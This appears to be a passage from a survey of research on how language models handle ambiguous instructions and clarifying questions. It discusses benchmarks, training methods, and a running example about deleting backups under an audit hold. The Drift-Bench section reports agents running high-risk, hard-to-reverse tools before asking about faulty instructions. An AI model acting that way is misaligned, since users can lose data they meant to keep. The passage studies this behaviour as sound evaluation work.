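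All three models would have done better by building perfectly and never asking questions. GPT had adjusted its confidence the most in the first experiment, but it asked almost no questions here. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, whereas people had asked the unreliable speaker more often than the other one.

The score measures building skill as well as judgement about questions. Gemini's questions got it nearly all the missing details, but it still built about six structures wrong per session. Each wrong structure scored 20 points less than a correct one, which lowered the total by about 115 points. Its unnecessary questions to the reliable speaker lowered the total by only 59. The total alone doesn't show that most of this loss came from building errors.

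The second experiment was also small. The models asked 168 questions in total, which implies only four sessions each. Claude's apparent preference for questioning the unreliable speaker rests on 38 questions against 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT almost never asked questions and Gemini constantly did, and these results are too extreme to be accidents of a small sample.

The comparison between confidence and questions has another weakness. The two experiments used separate conversations, and asking a model to rate its confidence after every attempt may make it consider the speaker more carefully. GPT might have noticed less when it wasn't asked for ratings. Still, the result shows that a model's confidence ratings are a poor guide to when it will ask a question.

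### Asking useful questions and knowing when to stop

A model that rarely asks clarifying questions may still ask good ones. On DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, although the average task contained more than two ambiguities. But about 95 per cent of its questions were appropriate, and nearly 90 per cent led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, but only 61 per cent of its questions led to progress.

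Tao and colleagues also compared what happened when models guessed immediately, searched repeatedly before guessing, or searched and then asked. Averaged over nine models, on a shared set of 146 ambiguous steps, the success rates were:

- 56.5 per cent for guessing immediately
- 51.9 per cent for searching repeatedly and then guessing
- 93.4 per cent for searching and then asking.

Tao and colleagues suggest that models which keep searching often detect that there are several candidates but fail to ask the user which one they meant. That is plausible, since more searching can't reveal which candidate the user had in mind. But each model chose its own approach at each step, so the steps on which it kept searching may have been harder. Asking also succeeded partly because the researchers kept only ambiguities that a single clue could resolve, and gave the simulated user that clue.

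A hint to look out for ambiguity improved models' detection of it more than their accuracy in answering questions. Averaged over ten models, the hint raised a combined score for detecting ambiguity from 45 to 65, while the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 29 to 34 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 became much better at detecting ambiguity but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

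Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how much asking questions helps models with programming tasks. They gave models shortened reports of the problems and required them to question GPT-4o, which played the user and had access to the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 per cent as many problems from the shortened reports as it did from the full ones. For Llama 3.1 70B the figure was 54 per cent, partly because it asked vague questions, such as whether there were any existing workarounds.

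Asking more questions wasn't always better. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but both got almost the same amount of information. The two Claude Sonnet models examined the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while Qwen often asked right away, even for details it could have looked up. Sometimes it asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway, and it solved slightly fewer problems when it was told which files to change than when it wasn't. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the program that the person reporting the problem often wouldn't know.

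A model also has to recognise when to stop asking and answer. For *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each one with six kinds of simulated user, giving 6,120 short dialogues. The test treats answering as correct if the user supplies the missing detail or refuses to say more. If the user replies vaguely, contradicts themselves, gives false information or changes the subject, the model should ask again.

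| Model | Precise user: answered | Refusing user: answered | Vague user: asked again | Contradictory user: asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 36% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 15% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 41% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 39% | 85% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 73% | 37% | 42% |

Four of the five models in Luo and colleagues' table more often asked too much than too little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept asking 63 per cent of the time after a precise user had already told it what it needed to know. The paper's conclusion that models generally ask too little fits only Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the five.

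Luo and colleagues also report that models do worse as conversations get longer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 87 per cent on the first turn to 51 on the second and 21 on the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 64, then rose to 80. The mix of cases may explain this rise, because precise and refusing users appear only in the two-turn dialogues. On the third turn the correct choice is always to ask, which favours a model that asks too often.

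Some of the test's "correct" choices are debatable. Luo and colleagues treat "Tell me about quantum computing" as ambiguous because the user hasn't said how much to cover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in response to only 27 per cent of such requests and lost marks for the rest, but many users would prefer a short overview to a question. Going ahead isn't always right when a user refuses to clarify, either. If a user won't say whether the January hold is over, deleting the file is no safer than it was before the model asked.

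### Acting before asking

Misunderstanding an instruction is more serious when a model can run commands than when it answers a question about a film, because the model may do damage before anyone notices the mistake. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this risk with seven models, including GPT-5.2. They chose tasks that at least two of three other models could complete from proper instructions, then introduced a fault into each instruction. The fault could obscure the user's goal, add a false assumption, change or remove a necessary value, or make the wording ambiguous.

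Some tasks involved an operating system or database, where the model could inspect the current state. Others involved online services that it could use only by sending requests. When the models could not ask questions, they did much worse on both. Their average success fell by 41 to 50 per cent on system tasks, depending on the fault, and by 13 to 34 per cent on service tasks, where false assumptions caused the largest drop. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because a model can hardly guess the original value if the instruction contains a different but plausible one.

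Bao and colleagues also recorded whether models used high-risk tools before asking an effective question. In the relevant system tasks, models did this just over 40 per cent of the time when the instruction obscured the user's goal, and about 71 per cent of the time when it contained a false assumption or lacked a necessary value.

In these tests, the tasks with false assumptions are the closest equivalent to an order that conflicts with an agreement. The results don't necessarily contradict those from DiscoBench, where models noticed false statements fairly easily. A search model reads the evidence against a false statement before it answers, whereas a model with access to a database can run a command before it discovers the problem.

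However, the safety measure is strict and counts any use of a high-risk tool before a question, even if that use was harmless. A model that deleted the February and March backups and then asked about January would apparently fail, although every reading of the instruction called for those two deletions. The measure records the order of events, so it treats this model the same as one that deleted January's before asking.

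Models did better on system tasks when they could ask questions. The two tables with GPT-5.2's results disagree about how well it did without questions, so the other six models are a better guide. Their success rates rose by 12 to 23 percentage points when a value was missing or wrong, and by 5 to 17 points when the instruction contained a false assumption. False assumptions were probably harder to repair because a model may accept one without asking about it, whereas a missing date makes it clear what to ask.

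On service tasks, letting models ask questions made results worse, lowering success by 25 points when the wording was ambiguous, for example. Bao and colleagues found that some models stopped following the strict format for requests after switching into conversation. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the instruction and gave up instead of trying again. Something similar might explain Gemini's building errors in the block task, which also required a strict format, but Bila and colleagues don't report its accuracy separately for the instructions it asked about and the rest.

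In Drift-Bench, models completed about 57 per cent of tasks with simulated users who avoided giving details, and more than 67 per cent with those who were logical or quick to decide. The benchmark is unusual in varying how the simulated user behaves while also letting models take actions that are hard to reverse.

### What artificial ambiguity leaves out

People who leave something out usually expect the listener to recover it, but a researcher who shortens an instruction may remove exactly what a real speaker would have kept. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with incomplete reports that people had written. The real ones contained more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem, along with unfinished sentences and stray thoughts. The shortened reports may therefore make asking for clarification more useful than it would be in ordinary work. They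 may also make the gaps easier to notice, which would make the models' failures to notice them more striking.

Artificial gaps are still useful because the researchers know what the complete instruction was. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore avoided naturally incomplete reports. Without a verified full version, they couldn't have told whether a model succeeded because a question had supplied the missing information or for some other reason. Even with a full version, a correct guess doesn't prove that the model interpreted the instruction well. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from its own knowledge, and the researchers mention that a model may have seen the original reports in training.

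AmbigQA avoids part of this problem because its questions come from real searches, but it doesn't test how a model treats an agreement made earlier in a conversation. *Build What I Mean* does include a shared history, though only of twenty instructions about coloured blocks. None of these tests combines a real agreement, a later order that seems to conflict with it, and a user who might have forgotten the agreement, so we can't tell from them how often a model would delete the January backup.

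Simulated users are also unusually good at answering questions. The model playing the user usually has the true goal in its prompt, even when it is playing someone vague or uncooperative. The user in *Ambig-SWE* admits when a detail isn't in the full report, and the one in *Build What I Mean* always answers correctly. A real user who has forgotten the hold would confidently give the wrong answer, so asking might help less than these scores suggest.

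Most of the tests also don't account for answers that state their assumptions. The researchers typically sort responses into asking and answering, or count questions and correct results. Someone who asks who played Annie may be happy with "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn did", but Su and Cardie have no category for that kind of answer. In the block task, a model can't say "I've used blue again, so tell me if that's wrong" and correct the structure before losing points. The tests may therefore underrate models that handle small doubts by stating their assumptions.

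There is some evidence that newer models do better, but release date does not reliably predict performance. With the neutral prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask questions on 81 per cent of the shortened reports, compared with 44 per cent for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. In DiscoBench, which includes the newest models in any of these tests, success without a hint ranged from 12 per cent for Qwen3.6-Max to 43 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 40 per cent and GPT-5.4 reached 28 per cent, although usage filters prevented GPT-5.4 from completing 37 of the questions.

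More capable models released since then may well score higher, but better searching alone probably wouldn't be enough. When Tao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on unambiguous questions, its success rate rose from 41 to 81 per cent, so it could already find most of the answers when the question was clear.

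## Training and prompting models to choose better

A model that can answer a clear question may still need help listing the possible readings of an unclear one, weighing them against the context, and deciding whether to ask for clarification. Developers can try to improve these steps through training or by adding a procedure that runs each time the model gets an instruction.

### Why training can reward a guess

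Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. Raters rank several possible next replies in a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this teaches models to guess. A rater who sees only the next reply can't tell whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer, so a complete answer that rests on an unstated assumption may look better than a question.

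Suppose four raters judge replies to "Who played Annie?" Three have the 1982 film in mind and one has the 2014 film. If the model names the 1982 actress, three raters get the answer they wanted and prefer it to a clarifying question. Training on the majority's choice then favours the guess, although it fails one user in four. Zhang and colleagues speculate that raters behave this way but did not measure it.

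*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with human ones in 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain clarification questions, follow-up questions or acknowledgements such as "I see".

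To find the cause, they compared versions of a smaller model, Mistral, before and after preference training. The table shows the percentage of each kind of message in the emotional-support conversations.

| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, trained on instructions | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral, with preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
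| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, with a corrective prompt | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes these habits. But in this comparison only follow-up questions declined, and the margins of error overlap. Clarification questions were already too rare for preference training to reduce them much further, so it can't fully explain why models ask so few.

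The corrective prompt made GPT-3.5 ask 50% more follow-up questions than people did, and ask them in more of the places where people had. But its agreement with people on when to ask a clarification question, which clears up an earlier remark, stayed at about chance.

These results describe models from 2023. By 2025 the problem was more mixed, since seven of the ten models in ClarifyMT-Bench usually kept asking even after a user had refused to say more. Luo and colleagues also had people rate the models' clarification questions from 0 to 5. The ratings agreed moderately well with those of GPT-4.1, which rated questions about a concrete missing detail higher than questions about a vague goal. But these ratings don't show whether users would choose a question over an immediate answer, since a user may find a question sensible and still wish the model had just done the task.

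### Rating the conversation instead of the reply

Zhang and colleagues proposed judging a question by what happens after the user answers it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model produces several replies, some of which answer the request and some of which ask a question.
2. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, respond to each question.
3. The model uses each response to give a final answer.
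4. Each original reply gets a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

For the four people asking about Annie, guessing scores 3/4, and asking a good question scores 4/4 if the model uses all four answers correctly. If it could use only two of them correctly, asking would score 2/4, which is worse than guessing. Training on these scores therefore rewards asking only when the model can use the answers well enough to outscore the guess.

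The researchers tested this method on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. Compared with ordinary preference training, it improved F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system gives with the share of its answers that are expected, by 4 to 5 per cent. A version that could either ask or answer chose between them about 3 per cent more accurately. These gains are modest, and they have more to do with deciding whether to ask than with working out what a speaker probably meant.

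The method can also encourage needless questions, because it creates one simulated user for each distinct answer, however many annotators gave it. The three people thinking of the 1982 film would count as one user, so the guess would score 1/2 instead of 3/4. For "Delete the old backups", a user who still wants January kept and a user who has lifted the hold would count equally, although the first was twelve times as likely in our earlier calculation. The method would therefore favour asking, whereas the expected-loss calculation favoured keeping January and telling the user.

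Breaking ties in favour of answers also does little to discourage questions. If guessing satisfied 50 users out of 100 and asking satisfied 51, asking would be preferred even though all 100 had to reply. Weighting the users by how common their readings are and subtracting a fixed amount for each question would fix both problems. That amount would have to be measured with real users, because simulated ones never get tired of answering.

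### Imagining how the user would answer

Another approach leaves the model's training alone and estimates, for each request, how much its users' intentions are likely to differ. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, call their version Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarification question and then answers it ten times in the role of the user. A second program groups answers that mean the same thing. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the uncertainty is the entropy

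*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

One of their examples asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. In 80 per cent of the simulated answers the user wanted the number she won, and in the rest the number of nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Another example is a sentence about a "trunk", which a translator must render as either part of a car or a storage chest. The split there was 60 to 40, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. A system that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the trunk.

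Zhang and Choi separate two reasons a model may be unsure. When asked about someone's awards, it may not know which count the user wants, or it may know which count but not the number. Asking the user helps only in the first case. Their method, Intent-Sim, aims to pick out the requests where asking would help by measuring disagreement about intentions instead of answers.

Intent-Sim was only slightly better than chance at identifying requests that would benefit from a clarifying question. It was scored on how often it ranked such a request above one that wouldn't benefit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task, and had the best score of any method in four of them. When GPT-3 answered factual questions and could ask for clarification on 30 per cent of them, Intent-Sim's choices gave 49 per cent of the improvement that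 came from asking about all of them. An older method that samples answers instead of intentions did equally well. In translation, Intent-Sim's choices gave only 24 per cent of the improvement, less than random choices would be expected to give.

Even these figures depend on good clarifying questions, because GPT-3.5 was given the list of possible readings when it wrote them. The experiment also shows why common readings should count for more. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 percentage points when every reading had equal weight, but by only 10 when the test reflected how annotators understood the original questions.

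Entropy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. For "Delete *all* the old backups", we estimated a 73 per cent chance that the user had lifted the hold and a 27 per cent chance that she had forgotten it. That gives an entropy of 0.84, so a system that could ask only one question would still ask about the trunk, and might then delete a file the auditor needs.

The imagined users also have only the knowledge the model gives them. If the model doesn't imagine any of the ten having forgotten about the audit, they will all agree that January should be removed, and the entropy will be zero. They also don't represent any particular person. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that likely intentions depend on time, place and individual preferences, which their method doesn't take into account.

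Robotics researchers have tried a related approach, in which the robot keeps every action that might be right and asks the user for clarification if more than one remains. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set the minimum score for keeping an action, so that the right action is kept with a chosen probability. In *AmbiK* (2025), Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues tested three such methods on instructions to a kitchen robot, with GPT-4 and three other models. The robot typically either never asked or always asked. The GPT models in particular tended to score their first choice much higher than the others, so only one action was kept and the robot carried it out without asking.

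When the researchers reran one of these methods on an older and simpler set of tasks, it succeeded on 79 per cent of them but asked for help on 80 per cent. People ask much less often. Ivanova and colleagues cite figures showing that clarifications make up about 4 per cent of spontaneous conversation and 11 per cent of interactions in which one person follows another's instructions.

### Keeping track of what the user has said

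ClarifyAgent, which Luo and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, is designed for longer exchanges. One module lists the details the task needs and marks each as filled, unfilled or in conflict. A second predicts what kind of user is replying, and a third keeps the list up to date. A planner then decides whether to ask again or answer, and the final module can state a remaining assumption in the form "If you mean X". The agent calls the language model five times for each decision.

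Luo and colleagues compared it with Intent-Sim on the second turn of their simulated conversations. The first three columns of numbers show how often each method made the choice they counted as correct, and the last shows the average over all six kinds of user. The numbers in the row for always asking follow from their scoring rules.

| Method | Precise user: answered | Refusing user: answered | Vague user: asked again | Average |
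|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48% | 44% | 76% | 71% |
| Llama with Intent-Sim | 23% | 15% | 83% | 62% |
| Llama with ClarifyAgent | 58% | 82% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 97% | 73% | 37% | 58% |
| Qwen with Intent-Sim | 65% | 50% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen with ClarifyAgent | 85% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Always asking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

Llama did worse with Intent-Sim, mostly because it asked questions of users who had already answered or refused. This is a harsh test of a method designed for a single request, but it shows that a method for getting a model to ask questions doesn't necessarily help it decide when to stop. Both Intent-Sim averages are lower than the score for asking every time.

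ClarifyAgent's gains are large, though it made Qwen ask precise users needless questions in 15 per cent of cases instead of 3. The test also suits ClarifyAgent unusually well, because its module for guessing the kind of user chooses from the same six types that Luo and colleagues used to write the simulated replies, and the type alone determines whether asking or answering counts as correct. When they removed this module from the Qwen version, the average fell from 88 to 81.5 per cent, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Real users, however, won't fit the six types so neatly.

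Sorting users into types is also different from learning how a particular person speaks. If a user has forgotten the audit and says "Yes, January too", the agent would probably classify her as precise, because she supplied the missing detail clearly and without hesitation. It would then mark the question as settled and delete the file. A list that included the earlier agreement might reveal a conflict, but only if the first module identified the agreement as relevant.

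### Practising on what the speaker could have said

Training can also target how models interpret instructions. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught models to compare a speaker's words with other things she might have said. By this reasoning, the missing "all" in "Delete the old backups" was evidence that the user wanted January kept.

The model produces its own training material:

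1. It writes short scenarios with a question about what someone meant, and an answer. It then scores their quality and discards the worse half. For Qwen3-14B, this left 3,000 of 6,000.
2. It solves the problems with instructions to consider what the speaker would have said if she had meant something else. Solutions that the same model judges correct go into the training set.
3. Training on these solutions leaves out the special instructions, so the model learns to make the comparison unprompted.
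4. Reinforcement learning then rewards further answers that the model judges correct.

Park and colleagues also trained a control version the same way, but with general instructions to think about the speaker's meaning. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on tests of varied pragmatic questions (PragMega), indirect yes-or-no answers (Ludwig), and expressions that use the name of one thing for another (MetoQA).

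| Version | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Control training | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| PragReST | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

Practice of any kind accounts for 3 of the 5.5 percentage points gained, and comparing alternatives accounts for the other 2.5. The control makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after test. However, the difference on PragMega alone is well within the margin of error. The trained model came within a point of the available human scores on all three tests, and its performance in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

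This method improves how a model weighs context. On PragMega, errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and errors from reading too literally fell from 30 to 15. Errors from drawing conclusions that the context didn't support did not fall. A model that has learned to consider what else a speaker could have said may wrongly assume that she had other choices, for example when she was picking from a menu of short commands.

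The training also doesn't teach a model to recognise when it can't tell what someone meant. The quality check discards ambiguous scenarios, and the tests reward choosing an interpretation rather than asking for clarification. A model could get better at finding the most likely reading while becoming less inclined to check it with the user, and these results wouldn't show that it was checking less.

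### Letting a model propose the alternatives

The Rational Speech Acts calculation depends on a list of what the speaker could have said, and for the backups we had to write that list by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) use language models to write such lists. They combine the lists with fixed rules from other theories of pragmatics, but the lists could also be used in a Rational Speech Acts calculation.

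One of their studies follows Grice. In one example, someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song." A language model first judges which expectations of a cooperative speaker Betsy has violated, such as giving enough information. It then proposes four things she might have meant, and the system picks the multiple-choice option that best matches these proposals. The expected answer is that Alex's performance was dull.

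Across three language models, this method was more accurate than asking the same model the multiple-choice question directly. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, accounted for the improvement, while GPT-4o gained little or nothing. People rated the proposed meanings about as natural as ones the researchers had written. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had flagged almost every expectation as violated.

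The system still did better than asking the question directly when they removed those judgements entirely, and even when they replaced the expectations with irrelevant ones, such as whether Betsy's reply provides evidence that Paris is in France. The full version did somewhat better than either of these, but much of the gain seems to come from making the model write down several meanings before it chooses.

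The method therefore helps most with listing readings. For the backups, a model could probably suggest that the user has forgotten the hold, which a hearer in a hurry might not consider, but it is less clear that the model could say how likely this is. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models were better at intuitive judgements, such as how typical a situation is, than at applying theoretical terms. Asking a model how often people forget such agreements may therefore work better than asking whether the user has violated a maxim. Proposals also need checking against the facts. In another of their studies, a few of the models' descriptions of objects included details that the models had not been given.

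### Checking whether a change helps

A developer who wants to use one of these methods needs to know whether it improves the step that was failing, and how many extra questions it causes. The following procedure covers both:

1. Write instructions in pairs that differ only in the relevant detail. In *AmbiK*, one instruction has the robot pour coffee into "a mug" when there are two, and its partner specifies the ceramic one. For the backups, one conversation could leave the January hold in place and another could end it before the order.
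2. Include some instructions that leave a gap people fill without asking, such as what to toast bread in.
3. Before running the test, set a loss for each kind of mistake and a price for each question.
4. Compare the changed model with the original, with a control that gets similar extra training or computing time, and with the simple policies of always and never asking.
5. Record separately which readings the model lists, which one it chooses, whether it asks or states an assumption, and what it does before the user replies.
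6. Vary the users. Include one whose omissions are reliable, one whose omissions mislead, and one who has forgotten an agreement and confidently gives the wrong answer.
7. Add up the losses, and repeat the sum with higher and lower prices for questions.

An invented example shows what the clear instructions add. Suppose a model gets 20 ambiguous orders and 80 clear ones. At first it asks no questions and misreads 10 of the ambiguous orders. After a change, it asks about 18 of the ambiguous orders and misreads one of the other two, but it also asks about 24 of the clear ones. Each question carries a penalty of 2, as before, and everyone answers correctly.

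The change prevents nine mistakes. If each mistake carries a penalty of 5, like leaving an unwanted file on the disk, the change reduces the total penalty by 45. Questions about the ambiguous orders add 36, so the change would look worthwhile in a test without clear orders. Questions about the clear orders raise the added penalty to 84, so the original model is better unless the penalty for each mistake is more than about 9.3.
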